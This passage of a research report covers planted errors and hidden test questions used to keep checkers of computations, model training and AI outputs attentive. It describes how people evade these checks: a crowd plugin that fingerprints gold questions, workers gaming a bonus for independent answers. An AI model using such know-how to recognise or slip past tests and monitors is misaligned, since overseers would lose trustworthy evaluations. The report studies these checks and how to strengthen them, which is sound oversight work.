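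Under the new proposal, at least two randomly chosen solvers run each task and split the fee equally. They must supply evidence that they ran it independently. If they disagree, a verification game decides who is right. An attacker with a sixth of the accounts would control both solvers at most 2.8% of the time or, if a task had three solvers, all three less than 0.5% of the time. Three solvers would therefore give about the same security as one solver and six checkers in the original design.

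Koch and Reitwießner acknowledge that solvers in their version would have to do extra work to prove their independence, and that any pools that did form might be more dangerous. They conclude that only experience can show which version is better.

Teutsch and colleagues described two further problems. One is a "jackpot spiral". If TrueBit's currency loses value, the fund can no longer pay large enough jackpots for some tasks. Applications that depend on those tasks fail, which lowers the currency's value further. Their solution was to create new currency for each reward instead of drawing on a fund.

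The other problem is that a customer can submit a task with hidden input data, so that nobody else can solve or check it, and then claim any jackpot under another identity. By doubling the size of the task each time, the customer eventually wins a jackpot that exceeds everything spent so far. Rare forced errors make this strategy impractical. After 30 tasks, starting at $1, the customer would have spent more than $1 billion and had only a 3% chance of a forced error. Frequent forced errors would make the strategy affordable, whereas for raters, risk aversion and the effects of experience are reasons to plant errors often.

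Teutsch and colleagues mention that forcing an error on every task would also stop the betting. A checker could then report an error without looking and always be correct, so checkers would have to say which of the solver's two answers was wrong.

### Easter eggs and flags

Landis considered adding deliberate mistakes to optimistic rollups and saw two practical difficulties. Probably only some operators, such as those belonging to the foundation behind the system, would make the mistakes, so checkers might examine only those operators' work. Someone would also have to cover the deposits those operators lost. TrueBit avoids both problems because any solver can receive a forced error and loses no deposit for presenting it. If a company plants errors in only one model's outputs, however, its raters could learn to neglect the other models' outputs.

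Landis also suggested hiding rewards, or "Easter eggs", that a checker would find by searching properly but not by challenging at random. If their average value at least covers the cost of a search, checkers have a reason to search even when every result is correct. Landis did not explain how to hide the rewards.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for checking whether someone has trained an AI model as promised. The trainer divides the work into stages and publishes a hash of the model after each one. Checkers then repeat randomly chosen stages and compare the results.

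Zhao and colleagues prove that if checking takes effort and checkers can report only "success" or "fail", no payment rule can keep both the trainer and the checkers always honest. If the trainer never cheats, "success" is always the right report, so a checker can give it without checking. Checkers therefore need something to find even when the trainer is honest.

Zhao and colleagues rejected the idea of planting false training records for checkers to find. If most stages in a planted record were false, a checker could expose it by repeating a single stage and would have no reason to check more. If only a few were false, someone would have to do a great deal of real training to produce the record. Putting a false stage into a genuine training run would spoil every later stage and the finished model.

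The protocol instead uses harmless "flags". The order of a model's training data depends on a number called a random seed, which the protocol specifies for each stage. In a flagged stage, the trainer uses one of two alternative seeds, which leaves the training just as valid. The trainer commits in advance to a hidden list of flagged stages. A checker who repeats a flagged stage with the normal seed gets a different result, and then has to repeat it with an alternative seed to identify the flag. There are two types of flag because, with only one, a checker could report a flag after any mismatch without investigating further. The penalty for guessing the wrong type is larger than the reward for guessing the right one.

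In their tests, Zhao and colleagues flagged 20% of the stages. At that rate, a checker repeats an average of 1.2 stages for each stage examined, so the reward for a flag must be at least six times the cost of repeating one stage. Their formula requires more than 11 times that cost, well above the minimum.

The payment still gives checkers little reason to distinguish a flag from fraud. If a stage matches neither the normal seed nor the first alternative, a checker who thinks cheating is rare will report the second type of flag without testing for it. A trainer who fakes a stage and labels it a flag therefore has about an even chance of escaping detection when someone checks that stage. Zhao and colleagues accept this because checkers examine several stages, and a trainer has to fake many to save much work.

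The experiments used two small image-recognition tasks. The protocol caught every attempt to pass off a stolen, previously trained or fabricated model, but trainers who falsified only some stages could escape detection, depending on how many stages the checkers examined. These results show how well the protocol detected cheating, but not how people would respond to the rewards.

### Whether anyone used forced errors

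There seems to be no public evidence of a forced error in live use. An early prototype, *incentive layer*, included forced errors, but its code page now marks it as deprecated. According to CoinClear, a weak source because its reviews are unsigned, TrueBit launched on Ethereum in 2021 and has had minimal activity since.

The project, which now spells its name Truebit, says its Ethereum version rewards participants for correctly solving tasks. This description refers to the 2017 paper but does not mention forced errors. Separate Truebit documentation describes a bonus for solvers and checkers when verification succeeds, and a temporary subsidy for every task. This resembles paying for each check, which Teutsch and Reitwießner had rejected. The live version could also include jackpots, but a little-used network would provide hardly any evidence of whether they worked.

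The company now encourages users to move to a successor, Truebit Verify. Truebit's *Don't just trust, verify* says that operators must lock up currency as collateral and are paid for their work.

### From computations to model outputs

TrueBit's tasks have one right answer, and checkers find forced and real errors the same way, by running the computation and comparing results. The share of forced errors they catch therefore carries over to real errors. The solver can choose any wrong answer, however implausible, because checkers see only its hash. When errors are planted in a model's answers, raters see the wording, so an implausible error can be easy to spot, and raters who catch the planted errors may still miss the model's own.

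The verification game also has no equivalent for most model outputs. It can settle whether a given program outputs 42, but not whether a summary omits something important or legal advice is sound. Tests can settle some disputes about code. If anyone could repeat a model's run exactly, TrueBit's method could establish that a company ran the promised model on a given prompt, but not that the model's answer was true.

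An employer who plants errors can use several parts of the design. The employer can keep the original output and restore it after the check. The employer can also publish a hash of the list of planted errors in advance instead of giving the list to an outsider. Raters can later use the hash to confirm that nobody changed the list. The employer should reveal the list only after all reports are final, and should not let raters compare the altered output with the original. An employer who knows the raters' identities doesn't need to halve their rewards to stop them from posing as several people.

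The seeding rate of one in a thousand is less suitable for people, who check far fewer items than a computer can.

Flags would be harder to adapt to rating a model's answers. A checker who repeats a stage of training can detect both flags and false results, because the specified seed determines what the result should have been. A rater has no such reference for a model's answer and could notice a harmless change only if it stood out. Noticing it would again prove only that the rater had read the answer, not that they had checked it.

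## Experiments that pay people to catch wrong AI suggestions

The payment rule for raters assumes that people check more carefully when they earn more for catching an error. Several experiments have tested a similar assumption by showing people wrong AI suggestions and paying some of them extra for right answers. The extra money helped in some experiments but had no clear effect in others, including the largest one with planted errors.

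### Wrong figures in emissions tables

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, one at a time, with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". They had to decide whether the figure was correct. (Scope 1 covers a company's own emissions, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions such as business travel.)

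The researchers had written these statements. They planted four kinds of error that language models had made on the same task: a figure for the wrong year, a figure for the wrong scope, a miscopied or invented number, and a figure that broke the task's rules. One rule, for example, excluded totals that covered only part of a company. Experts had already established the right answers. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Only the remaining seven, four of which were wrong, counted toward the scores.

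Everyone received £1.95. Half of the participants also learned, just before they started, that the most accurate 10% would get another £0.75. This offer had no clear effect on accuracy. People who saw it rejected slightly more suggestions, including correct ones, but the difference was too small to matter.

A week before the experiment, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more of the planted errors and were more accurate overall, but they also raised more false alarms. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else that goes with scepticism may explain the difference. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make people noticeably more suspicious afterwards.

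The bonus was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person, or less than a penny per table. Someone who doubled their chance of reaching the top 10% through extra care would have gained another 7.5 pence on average, for a task that took about nine minutes. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or have seemed out of reach, or that participants may already have been doing their best.

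### When reporting an error takes extra work

Another part of the experiment casts some doubt on whether everyone was already doing their best. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions, missing more planted errors but raising fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, versus 66% for the others, though this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics.

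Some people probably let an error pass to avoid the extra work. Others may have dropped an objection because they couldn't find a better figure, which is what an employer would want when the objection is mistaken.

Both effects matter to an employer who asks raters to document each catch. The payment for a catch has to cover the time spent writing the report as well as reading the output, or raters will leave out errors that are tedious to explain. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. Splitting the work this way would remove the reason to stay silent but would also make it easier to flag everything.

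### Mazes at one cent and at fifty

Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when offered a larger bonus for correct answers. In the experiment, 114 people solved difficult mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Each person earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other. The study measured the bonus's effect only on wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show whether people also rejected more of the right ones.

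Making the errors easier to see reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than raising the bonus did. Half of the participants saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and the estimated effect of this was more than twice that of the higher bonus. In an earlier experiment, Vasconcelos et al. also marked the places where the route went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw these marks accepted a wrong suggestion.

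A formula from Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, helps explain why the size of the bonus matters. Someone who wants to earn as much as possible for their effort accepts the AI's suggestion when

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − cost of effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose solving a maze takes effort worth 5 cents and there is no penalty. If a right answer earns 50 cents, solving the maze is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. If a right answer earns one cent, solving the maze is never worthwhile, because it can add at most one cent to expected earnings.

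### Film questions that the AI got wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used natural errors, choosing questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. The questions were about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Only some participants could see the model's answers. In three of the experiments, each with more than 800 people, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing if they declined to answer.

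The table gives the percentage of questions that people answered correctly:

| Experiment | No AI, no bonus | No AI, bonus | AI, no bonus | AI, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer on request | 28 | 33 | 10 | 17 |
| AI answer on request, with reminders of the bonus | 28 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| AI answer shown automatically, with reminders | 27 | 27 | 7 | 14 |

The bonus consistently helped people who had access to the AI's wrong answers. When they could choose whether to see an answer, people with the bonus asked for it on 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 for people without the bonus. But they still got only about half as many questions right as people without the AI. In the last experiment, people with both the AI and the bonus answered 14% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 7%, so they lost an average of about 6.5 cents per question, while those with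 the bonus but no AI lost less than one cent.

This design can't measure false alarms. Because the AI was hardly ever right, a person who distrusted all of its answers would have done as well as one who could tell which were wrong.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave an AI assistant hidden instructions that made it right on some reasoning questions and wrong on others. In one experiment, they also gave participants feedback and a reward for each right answer (20 cents plus a lottery entry, according to Winsome Marketing, a secondary source). The reward and feedback changed overall performance, but wrong advice still made people less accurate than they were without the assistant. Because participants received the reward and feedback together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

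Shaw told PsyPost that showing people an AI answer is different from letting them decide whether to consult an assistant. This could make his results hard to compare with those of Beck and colleagues, whose participants always saw a suggestion. But the difference probably doesn't explain why the bonus failed in the emissions study, because the bonus in the film experiments raised the share of right answers by five to seven points when people could ask for the AI's answer and by seven points when it appeared automatically.

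### A bonus for checking Gemini's facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger bonus at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers to real users were accurate, so the errors occurred naturally. The test used 280 difficult sentences, on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Raters who judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right received an extra hour's pay.

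Unassisted raters were 67.3% accurate without the bonus and 68.9% accurate with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Raters who saw search results and selected evidence from the AI fact-checker were 73.3% accurate without the bonus and 72.4% with it. Other raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, and its mistakes still misled them even when they could earn a bonus.

The only sign of improvement was among unassisted raters on sentences that the AI fact-checker had judged wrongly. They were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus and 61.4% without it. This difference was barely statistically significant, and it was one of several comparisons. All of these scores combine missed errors with false alarms, so they don't show whether the bonus affected one more than the other.

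The raters worked more slowly when they could earn the bonus. They may have been checking more carefully, but the 80% accuracy rule also made it risky to judge many sentences. A rater who is right 67% of the time has about a 36% chance of reaching 80% after six sentences and about a 12% chance after 25.

### Paying people not to follow the AI

Holstein and colleagues tried to reward independent work directly. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures, with suggestions from an image-recognition model that made natural errors. People could accept the suggestion or choose an answer themselves. The researchers compared three ways of paying them:

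- 6 pence for every right answer
- 3 pence for every right answer, plus 3 pence if the person had chosen it without accepting the suggestion
- 3 pence for every right answer, plus 6 pence for choosing it independently, but only on pictures where the model had low confidence.

Under the first arrangement, people accepted about half of the suggestions. When they could earn a bonus on every picture for working independently, they accepted 13%, but their overall accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.2%. Many clicked to solve the picture themselves and then entered the model's answer to collect the bonus. One participant admitted to doing this when fairly sure the model was right.

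The bonus for low-confidence pictures worked better. On pictures that people usually identified better than the model, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. On pictures where the model was better, it rose from 81.4% to 87.1%, although people accepted fewer of the model's suggestions. The bonus therefore seems to have helped people catch more errors without causing many more false alarms. However, it also made people find the task more demanding and complete fewer pictures.

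When an error is planted, the employer knows what the rater should have found and doesn't need to reward independence itself. A rater who copies the model's answer there earns nothing. The experiment also suggests that paying extra where the model is uncertain can direct raters' attention better than paying the same everywhere. An employer could plant more errors in the outputs the model is uncertain about, provided that the model's confidence scores are reliable.

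### Misses from low effort and from lack of knowledge

Rewards can affect only some of the errors that raters miss. Suppose *k* is the share of errors that a rater would recognise if they checked carefully, and *e* is the share of those that they actually check carefully enough to find. Then

recall = k × e

share missed = (1 − k) + k × (1 − e)

1 − *k* is the share of errors missed through lack of knowledge, and *k* × (1 − *e*) is the share missed through low effort. If a rater could recognise 80% of the errors and checks three quarters of those carefully, recall is 60%. The rater misses 20% of the errors through lack of knowledge and another 20% through low effort. A bonus can raise *e* to one at most, so it cannot raise this rater's recall above 80%.

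Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested bonuses on different tasks. In the task closest to paying for planted errors, Mechanical Turk workers proofread articles into which the researchers had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. All earned 50 cents, and some could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. The bonus led them to find 1.3 more mistakes on average. Paying the extra dollar unconditionally worked equally well but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. A bonus of five cents had little effect. Ho and colleagues report how many real mistakes workers found, but not how many correct words they marked as wrong.

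A bonus also helped people spot differences between pictures, but not transcribe heavily accented speech. The transcribers got about 75% of the words right without a bonus, so there was room to improve. However, those who spent longer did no better, whereas proofreaders found 0.42 more mistakes for each additional minute they spent. Ho and colleagues suggest that the transcribers had reached the limit of their ability. They recommend running a small trial with fixed pay before offering a bonus, to see whether people who take longer do better work.

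In the emissions study, the simple correlation between time spent and accuracy was below 0.04. After adjusting for other characteristics, Beck and colleagues found that slower participants were more accurate, so effort probably had some effect. But the errors people missed suggest that knowledge mattered more than effort for some tables. Participants caught 82% of the miscopied figures and about 77% of the figures for the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of those that broke the task's rules.

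People caught 82% of the miscopied figures and 31% of the rule violations. Suppose that anyone who checked a table carefully would recognise a miscopied figure, and that people checked equally carefully for each kind of error. Then they checked carefully 82% of the time. A bonus that made them always check carefully would raise recall on miscopied figures from 82% to 100%, but on rule violations only from 31% to 38%.

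Lack of knowledge also causes false alarms. To judge one correct suggestion, participants had to understand two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% accepted it. In a related case, OpenAI's human reviewers missed bugs because they didn't know a particular Python library.

Employers can spend money on knowledge by hiring specialists or paying raters to train. In a later round of fact-checking by Jain and colleagues, unassisted raters without a bonus judged 74.1% of the same difficult sentences correctly, compared with 67.3% before. Some had practised on similar tasks in the meantime. The gain was about four times as large as the bonus's, but the researchers didn't assign practice at random, and the group of raters may have changed.

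Feedback can also help raters learn. Beck and colleagues describe no feedback during their task, so a participant who misunderstood a rule could repeat the mistake on every table. Planted errors allow immediate feedback because the answer is already known. The feedback also shows raters what planted errors look like.

### Pay for accuracy and pay per catch

All of the AI experiments rewarded right answers, whether people got them by rejecting a wrong suggestion or accepting a correct one. This discourages false alarms, but it gives people little reason to check an AI that is usually right.

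Suppose a company pays 10 cents for each correct judgement and 5% of the AI's suggestions are wrong. A rater who accepts everything earns 9.5 cents per item on average, and one who checks perfectly earns only half a cent more. If the company instead pays $2 for each error caught, the perfect checker still averages 10 cents per item, but the rater who accepts everything earns nothing. The company would again need to fine raters for false alarms.

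In most of these experiments, far more than 5% of the AI's suggestions were wrong. More than half of the scored suggestions in the emissions tables were wrong, as were almost all of the answers about films. Accuracy pay therefore gave participants more reason to check than it would give people reviewing a good model's output. A catch payment would probably have a larger effect on those reviewers than these results suggest, at least for errors they know how to recognise.

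### Whether the reward carries over to natural errors

None of these experiments paid people for catching planted errors and then measured whether they caught more of the natural ones. Ho and colleagues paid people for finding planted mistakes and measured how well they found mistakes of the same kind, in text that no AI had written. Jain and colleagues measured how well people found natural errors, but they also based the bonus on those errors, which required an answer for every sentence.

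No trials seem to fill this gap for code, summaries or medical text. Bonuses are common in research on AI advice. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of 88 papers, found that 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus. But when everyone can earn the bonus, there is no group without it for comparison. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), for example, the researchers promised every programmer an extra £1 for good code, then paid it to all of them because quality was hard to judge.

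A direct test would give two groups of raters the same AI outputs, containing both planted and natural errors. Both groups would receive a fixed wage, and one would also be paid for catching planted errors. Experts would have to find the natural errors beforehand, but the raters would not be told about them, and these errors would not affect their pay. The researchers would compare how many natural errors each group found and how many false alarms it raised.

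Such a trial wouldn't need to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in recall on natural errors from 50% to 60%, each group would need about 390 opportunities to find one. If every rater saw ten natural errors, each group would need about 40 raters, or somewhat more because the same person's results tend to be alike. Finding and confirming the natural errors would probably cost more than paying the raters.

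## Test questions in crowd work, and how workers recognise them

Employers in crowd work mix *gold questions*, which are hidden questions with known answers, into jobs such as labelling pictures or sorting customer reviews. They pay or keep only the workers who get enough gold questions right. *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) described this as common practice in industry.

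Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) give the default settings of one platform, Figure Eight, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*. A new worker takes a quiz of ten gold questions. After that, every page of ten items contains one more gold question. The platform stops trusting workers who get fewer than 70% of the gold questions right.

A pass mark has its own drawbacks. Ipeirotis (2011), who also worked on *Beat the Machine*, pointed out that good workers have no reason to do better than the mark requires, and that employers dismiss workers just below it whose answers are still useful. He suggested paying according to quality instead. For example, if an employer needs three mediocre workers to get answers as reliable as one good worker's, each of the three might earn about a third of the good worker's pay.

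### Gold questions and planted errors

A gold question need not contain an error. A worker sorting shoe reviews may get a gold review whose correct label is "no complaint". Checco and colleagues say a good set of gold questions needs an even spread of correct answers, because workers otherwise come to expect one answer. Similarly, an employer who has workers check AI outputs can include some that it knows to be sound and directly count the false alarms on them.

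For long outputs, however, planted errors are easier to produce as tests than sound outputs. An expert has to check every statement in a two-page answer to certify it as free of errors, while someone planting an error only has to be sure about one change.

Gold questions and planted errors both stop working when workers can pick them out. Sometimes workers can recognise them by their wording, as with the questions in the trial by Liu and colleagues that told workers which option to choose. Their position can also reveal them, if every page contains exactly one. Even a gold question that looks like all the others is recognisable if it is repeated often enough.

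The platform can avoid showing a worker the same test question twice, but workers can ask one another which questions they were given. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of students who grade one another's homework. If a student asks the others whether they also had to grade the app in which the ball goes through the green wall, and they all did, the app is probably a test.

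### A pool of 50 questions

Suppose an employer has 50 gold questions and each worker sees a random ten of them, none twice. A worker who shares all ten covers 20% of the pool. The next worker's ten will overlap with these, so each addition to the list covers 20% of what is still missing. After *m* workers, the list covers on average

1 − 0.8^m

of the pool. This assumes that the workers know which items are tests, as they do if all ten appear in an opening quiz. If the employer scatters the tests through the ordinary work, workers have to infer them from repetition. When each ordinary item goes to three people, an item that four people have seen must be a test.

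| Workers who share | Pool covered, if the tests are in a quiz | Pool identified by repetition alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 12% |
| 20 | 99% | 59% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 40 | 99.99% | 97% |

Scattering the tests delays recognition but doesn't prevent it. Enlarging the pool from 50 questions to 500 would also delay it, because workers would have to share 114 quizzes instead of 11 to cover 90% of the pool.

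An employer who checks AI outputs may be in a weaker position than this, because each ordinary output often goes to only one rater. When that happens, any output that two raters have seen is a test, unless the employer also sends some ordinary outputs to several raters.

### A plugin that finds gold questions

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, designed a tool to automate this comparison, and tested it further in the 2020 paper. Each worker installs a browser plugin that converts every item on the page into a fingerprint and sends the fingerprint to a shared server. Similar items have similar fingerprints, so small differences in how a page loads don't matter. The server counts how often each fingerprint appears. Gold questions appear more often than ordinary ones, and once the counts separate into two groups, the plugin shows workers the probability that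 each item is a test.

The server receives neither the text of the items nor the workers' names, which makes it hard to prove who took part. The plugin shows workers where to concentrate but doesn't supply the answers.

The researchers first calculated how quickly this would work in a job with 2,000 ordinary items, 100 gold questions and Figure Eight's default settings. They counted a gold question as recognised once workers had reported it more than three times, because each ordinary item goes to only three people. By their calculation, the chance of recognition exceeds 99.9% after 50 workers have each done the quiz and one page.

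Those settings seem to imply a lower figure. Fifty workers who each see 11 of the 100 gold questions would report each question 5.5 times on average, and would report about 81% of the questions more than three times. Raising that share to 99.9% would take about 115 workers, which is still early in a job that needs about 670 workers if each does one page.

Next, they replayed the records of two real jobs in which people classified sentences by political topic. They assumed that every worker had the plugin, answered flagged questions as before, and guessed on any gold question that the plugin missed. In the larger job, 230 workers made 76,183 judgements, and 4.3% of the questions were gold. Once the server had collected enough reports, workers could skip about half the items on each page. Their accuracy on gold questions fell by only 4% and stayed above the pass mark.

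The other job was harder to exploit, because 12.4% of its questions were gold test questions and ten people had judged each ordinary item. When the researchers reduced either number, workers could finish in a fifth of the original time by answering two questions per page and ignoring the other eight. The employer would see hardly any change in its records.

These results depend on how many workers share reports. If only 10% do, the server has as much information at the end of the job as it would have had a tenth of the way through with everyone sharing, which is too little for the plugin to save much time. A high proportion of gold questions also protects the employer. In the calculated example, if more than 16% of questions are gold and each worker does three pages, the chance of recognition is still below 20% when a quarter of the work is complete.

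### What workers did with the flags

For the replayed jobs, Checco and colleagues assumed that workers would neglect everything the plugin didn't flag. To test this, they gave real workers pages of five shoe and clothing reviews, one of which was a gold question, and asked whether each review complained about size or fit. In total, 244 people took part across three versions of the task. One group had no plugin, another saw every gold question flagged, and a third saw unreliable flags.

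People with reliable flags spent more time on the flagged questions, but their accuracy on ordinary questions was 89%, compared with 66% for those without the plugin. The researchers suggest that knowing which questions were tests may have reduced stress.

The difference may instead have arisen because the group without the plugin did unusually badly. In a pilot run without any plugin, workers had got about 90% of the ordinary questions right. The difference across all pages was not statistically significant, although it became significant when the researchers left out the first three pages. Because the employer had supplied the plugin, workers also had reason to think someone was watching how they used it. People who install such a tool to save time may well behave as the simulation assumed. Checco and colleagues left open whether workers would adopt it at all.

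### Countermeasures and their costs

The obvious defence is a larger pool of gold questions. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job, because experts have to write them and are paid several times as much as crowd workers. Employers could also collect more judgements on each ordinary item, bringing the number closer to that for a gold question, but they pay for every judgement and the benefit was small.

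Always serving the gold question that workers had seen least, instead of drawing one at random, did not help either. It changed workers' accuracy by less than 2.5 percentage points and the time they saved by a few seconds. With a small pool, random selection already spreads the questions almost evenly. Checco and colleagues suggest that an employer could do the opposite and show a few gold questions very often, which might confuse a program that relies on counts falling into two groups, but they did not test this.

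Keeping the same workers for longer exposes fewer gold questions. Each new worker takes a quiz that exposes ten more, while a worker who stays exposes only one per page. Workers who stay also tend to improve with practice. An AI company with a stable group of raters has these advantages over a public platform, although colleagues who know each other can more easily tell each other which questions are tests.

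The employer can also look for signs that workers are using such a tool. Workers who guess on ordinary items will disagree with one another on those items but agree on the gold questions. They can hide this by all choosing the first option. They may also rush the ordinary items, but they can make their times look normal by working on several pages at once. A rule against fast workers would also catch honest people who are quick.

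### Programmatic gold

In 2011, Oleson and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to enlarge the pool, which they called programmatic gold. It is the closest that crowd work comes to planted errors. De Alfaro and colleagues summarise the procedure:

1. The employer writes a small set of gold questions by hand.
2. Workers who answer these correctly count as reliable.
3. When several reliable workers give the same answer to an ordinary item, the employer treats that answer as correct.
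4. Software alters the item to contain a common kind of error, which makes it a new gold question with a known answer.

For example, when three reliable workers agree that a business listing is right, the software can make a test from it by swapping in another business's telephone number. A person still has to work out which errors are common, but after that each new test costs very little. The employer can also aim the tests at the mistakes it most wants workers to notice.

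Its weak point is the third step. Agreement among reliable workers is good evidence about a telephone number but poor evidence about a long AI answer, in which they may all have missed the same error. This matters less than it seems, because the new test covers only the planted error, although the employer still has no record of the one the workers missed.

New errors do not automatically defeat the plugin. If the software makes 50 versions of one listing, each with a different wrong number, their fingerprints are nearly identical and the server counts them as one repeated item. Checco and colleagues consider programmatic gold an ideal defence only if the fingerprints differ enough, which takes careful design. The employer would have to alter 50 different listings once each. Language models make this easier for text and code, since they can plant a new error in every output. But a single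 model with a single prompt may produce certain kinds of error more often than others, as happened with the deliberate bugs in *BugPilot*, and raters could learn to recognise those kinds of error instead of specific items.

### Checking workers against one another

De Alfaro and colleagues proposed replacing gold questions with levels of workers under a supervisor. Every worker shares one item with somebody on the level above, without knowing which one, and is penalised if their answers differ. The supervisor checks only the top level, so their work doesn't grow with the number of workers. Because the chain ends with someone who knows the right answers, workers can't avoid penalties by all giving the same lazy answer, as they could if they only had to agree with each other.

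The scheme works better for tasks with varied answers than for finding rare errors. If one output in 20 contains an error, a rater who reports "no errors" for 20 outputs without reading them will be wrong about the shared output only 5% of the time. If each output takes $10 worth of effort to read, the penalty for a wrong report would have to be at least $4,000 to make reading all 20 worthwhile. Planting errors in the shared outputs would reduce this penalty, but someone would again have to write the errors.

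### Golden questions for language-model data

Liu and colleagues studied a contract in which a worker compares pairs of language-model answers and earns a bonus for passing a test on *n* golden questions.

In the simplest version of their mathematical model, a worker reads a share θ of the comparisons carefully and guesses on the rest. On a golden question with a certain answer, the worker is right with probability

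θ + (1 − θ) / 2

Someone who reads half of the comparisons is therefore right 75% of the time. If a test has two golden questions and allows no mistakes, this person passes 56% of the time, and someone who reads nothing passes 25% of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 18, those rates fall to 9% and 0.02%. Longer tests are much better at finding careless workers, but they also expose more of the pool of golden questions.

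To find suitable questions, Liu and colleagues use a reward model's estimate *p* of the probability that people will prefer one answer to the other. They define the reward model's certainty as

2 × |p − 1/2|

The reward model's certainty about a comparison is zero when it rates the answers equally good and one when it has no doubt. The company ranks its ordinary comparisons by certainty and uses the top *n* as golden questions, perhaps after an expert has reviewed them. In most of six collections of human judgements, the model agreed with people more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain. Because the golden questions come from the ordinary work, workers can't recognise them by their format.

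In the trial, 90 workers each made nine comparisons, judging which of two answers was safer. Two of the nine were golden questions, and workers who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 of the workers, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to pick a particular answer.

| Golden questions | Accuracy of workers who passed | Accuracy of workers who failed | Difference |
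|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The accuracy figures are for the seven ordinary comparisons. Disguised questions have an advantage of about four points, or less than a third of one comparison per worker, which chance could easily produce with groups this small. The trial measured how well golden questions identify people who don't work hard, but not whether the questions make people work harder, because everyone could earn the bonus.

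Selecting by certainty probably also has the same effect as planting only obvious errors, because the comparisons that a reward model scores with near certainty are likely to be the easiest for people too. In the trial, a model assigned a probability above 99.99% to the right answer for each golden question, while the threshold for ordinary questions was 90%. A worker who skims can notice that one answer explains how to smuggle weapons and the other advises against it, and still miss subtler differences.

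### Showing workers which items were tests

Gold questions can also be used to teach workers. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, told workers which items had been tests and what they had got wrong. They did this only after a worker had submitted an answer, so that nobody could save effort for the tests.

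Workers on Mechanical Turk drew boxes around every face in pictures that contained between one and 14 faces. The task resembles a search for errors in an output, since nobody knows beforehand how many there are. The score for each face was the area where the worker's box and the correct box overlapped, divided by the total area they covered, and a missed face scored zero. Without tests, workers did worse on pictures with more faces and overlooked a larger share of them.

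| Arrangement | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No tests, fixed pay | 73.7 |
| Visible gold after every few pictures | 75.5 |
| The same, with a bonus instead of a warning | 74.7 |
| Improved visible gold | 79.3 |
| No tests, small payment in advance and a bonus per correct face | 59.5 |

The improved version tested workers often at the start and less often later. After a failed test, it immediately gave the worker another, and it could block anyone who failed three in a row. A banner showed workers their current accuracy and whether it qualified for a bonus. Because these changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The difference between the version that warned workers for failing a test and the version that cost them a bonus was not statistically significant.

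The arrangement in the last row is the closest to a catch payment, and it scored much lower than fixed pay. Hettiachchi and colleagues think workers were unwilling to do extra work for money the employer had not guaranteed. An employer who pays mainly for catches could face the same distrust, and paying a reasonable wage in advance would help to avoid it.

Workers did better with visible gold than with no tests, but no group had hidden tests, so the study doesn't show whether visible tests work better than hidden ones. The score also ignores boxes drawn where there is no face, so it would not have penalised workers who raised more false alarms. Some of the improvement may have come from a change in who did the work, since many people left after a few tests.

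Visible gold questions also get used up, because a worker who knows that an item is a test can tell others. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that a plugin like the one Checco and colleagues designed could spread such warnings. Employers could reveal the answers only during a training period and use a separate, hidden pool of questions afterwards. With planted errors, they would also need to use different kinds of error in the two pools, or the training would teach raters what to look for in the tests.

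### Workers who ask a chatbot

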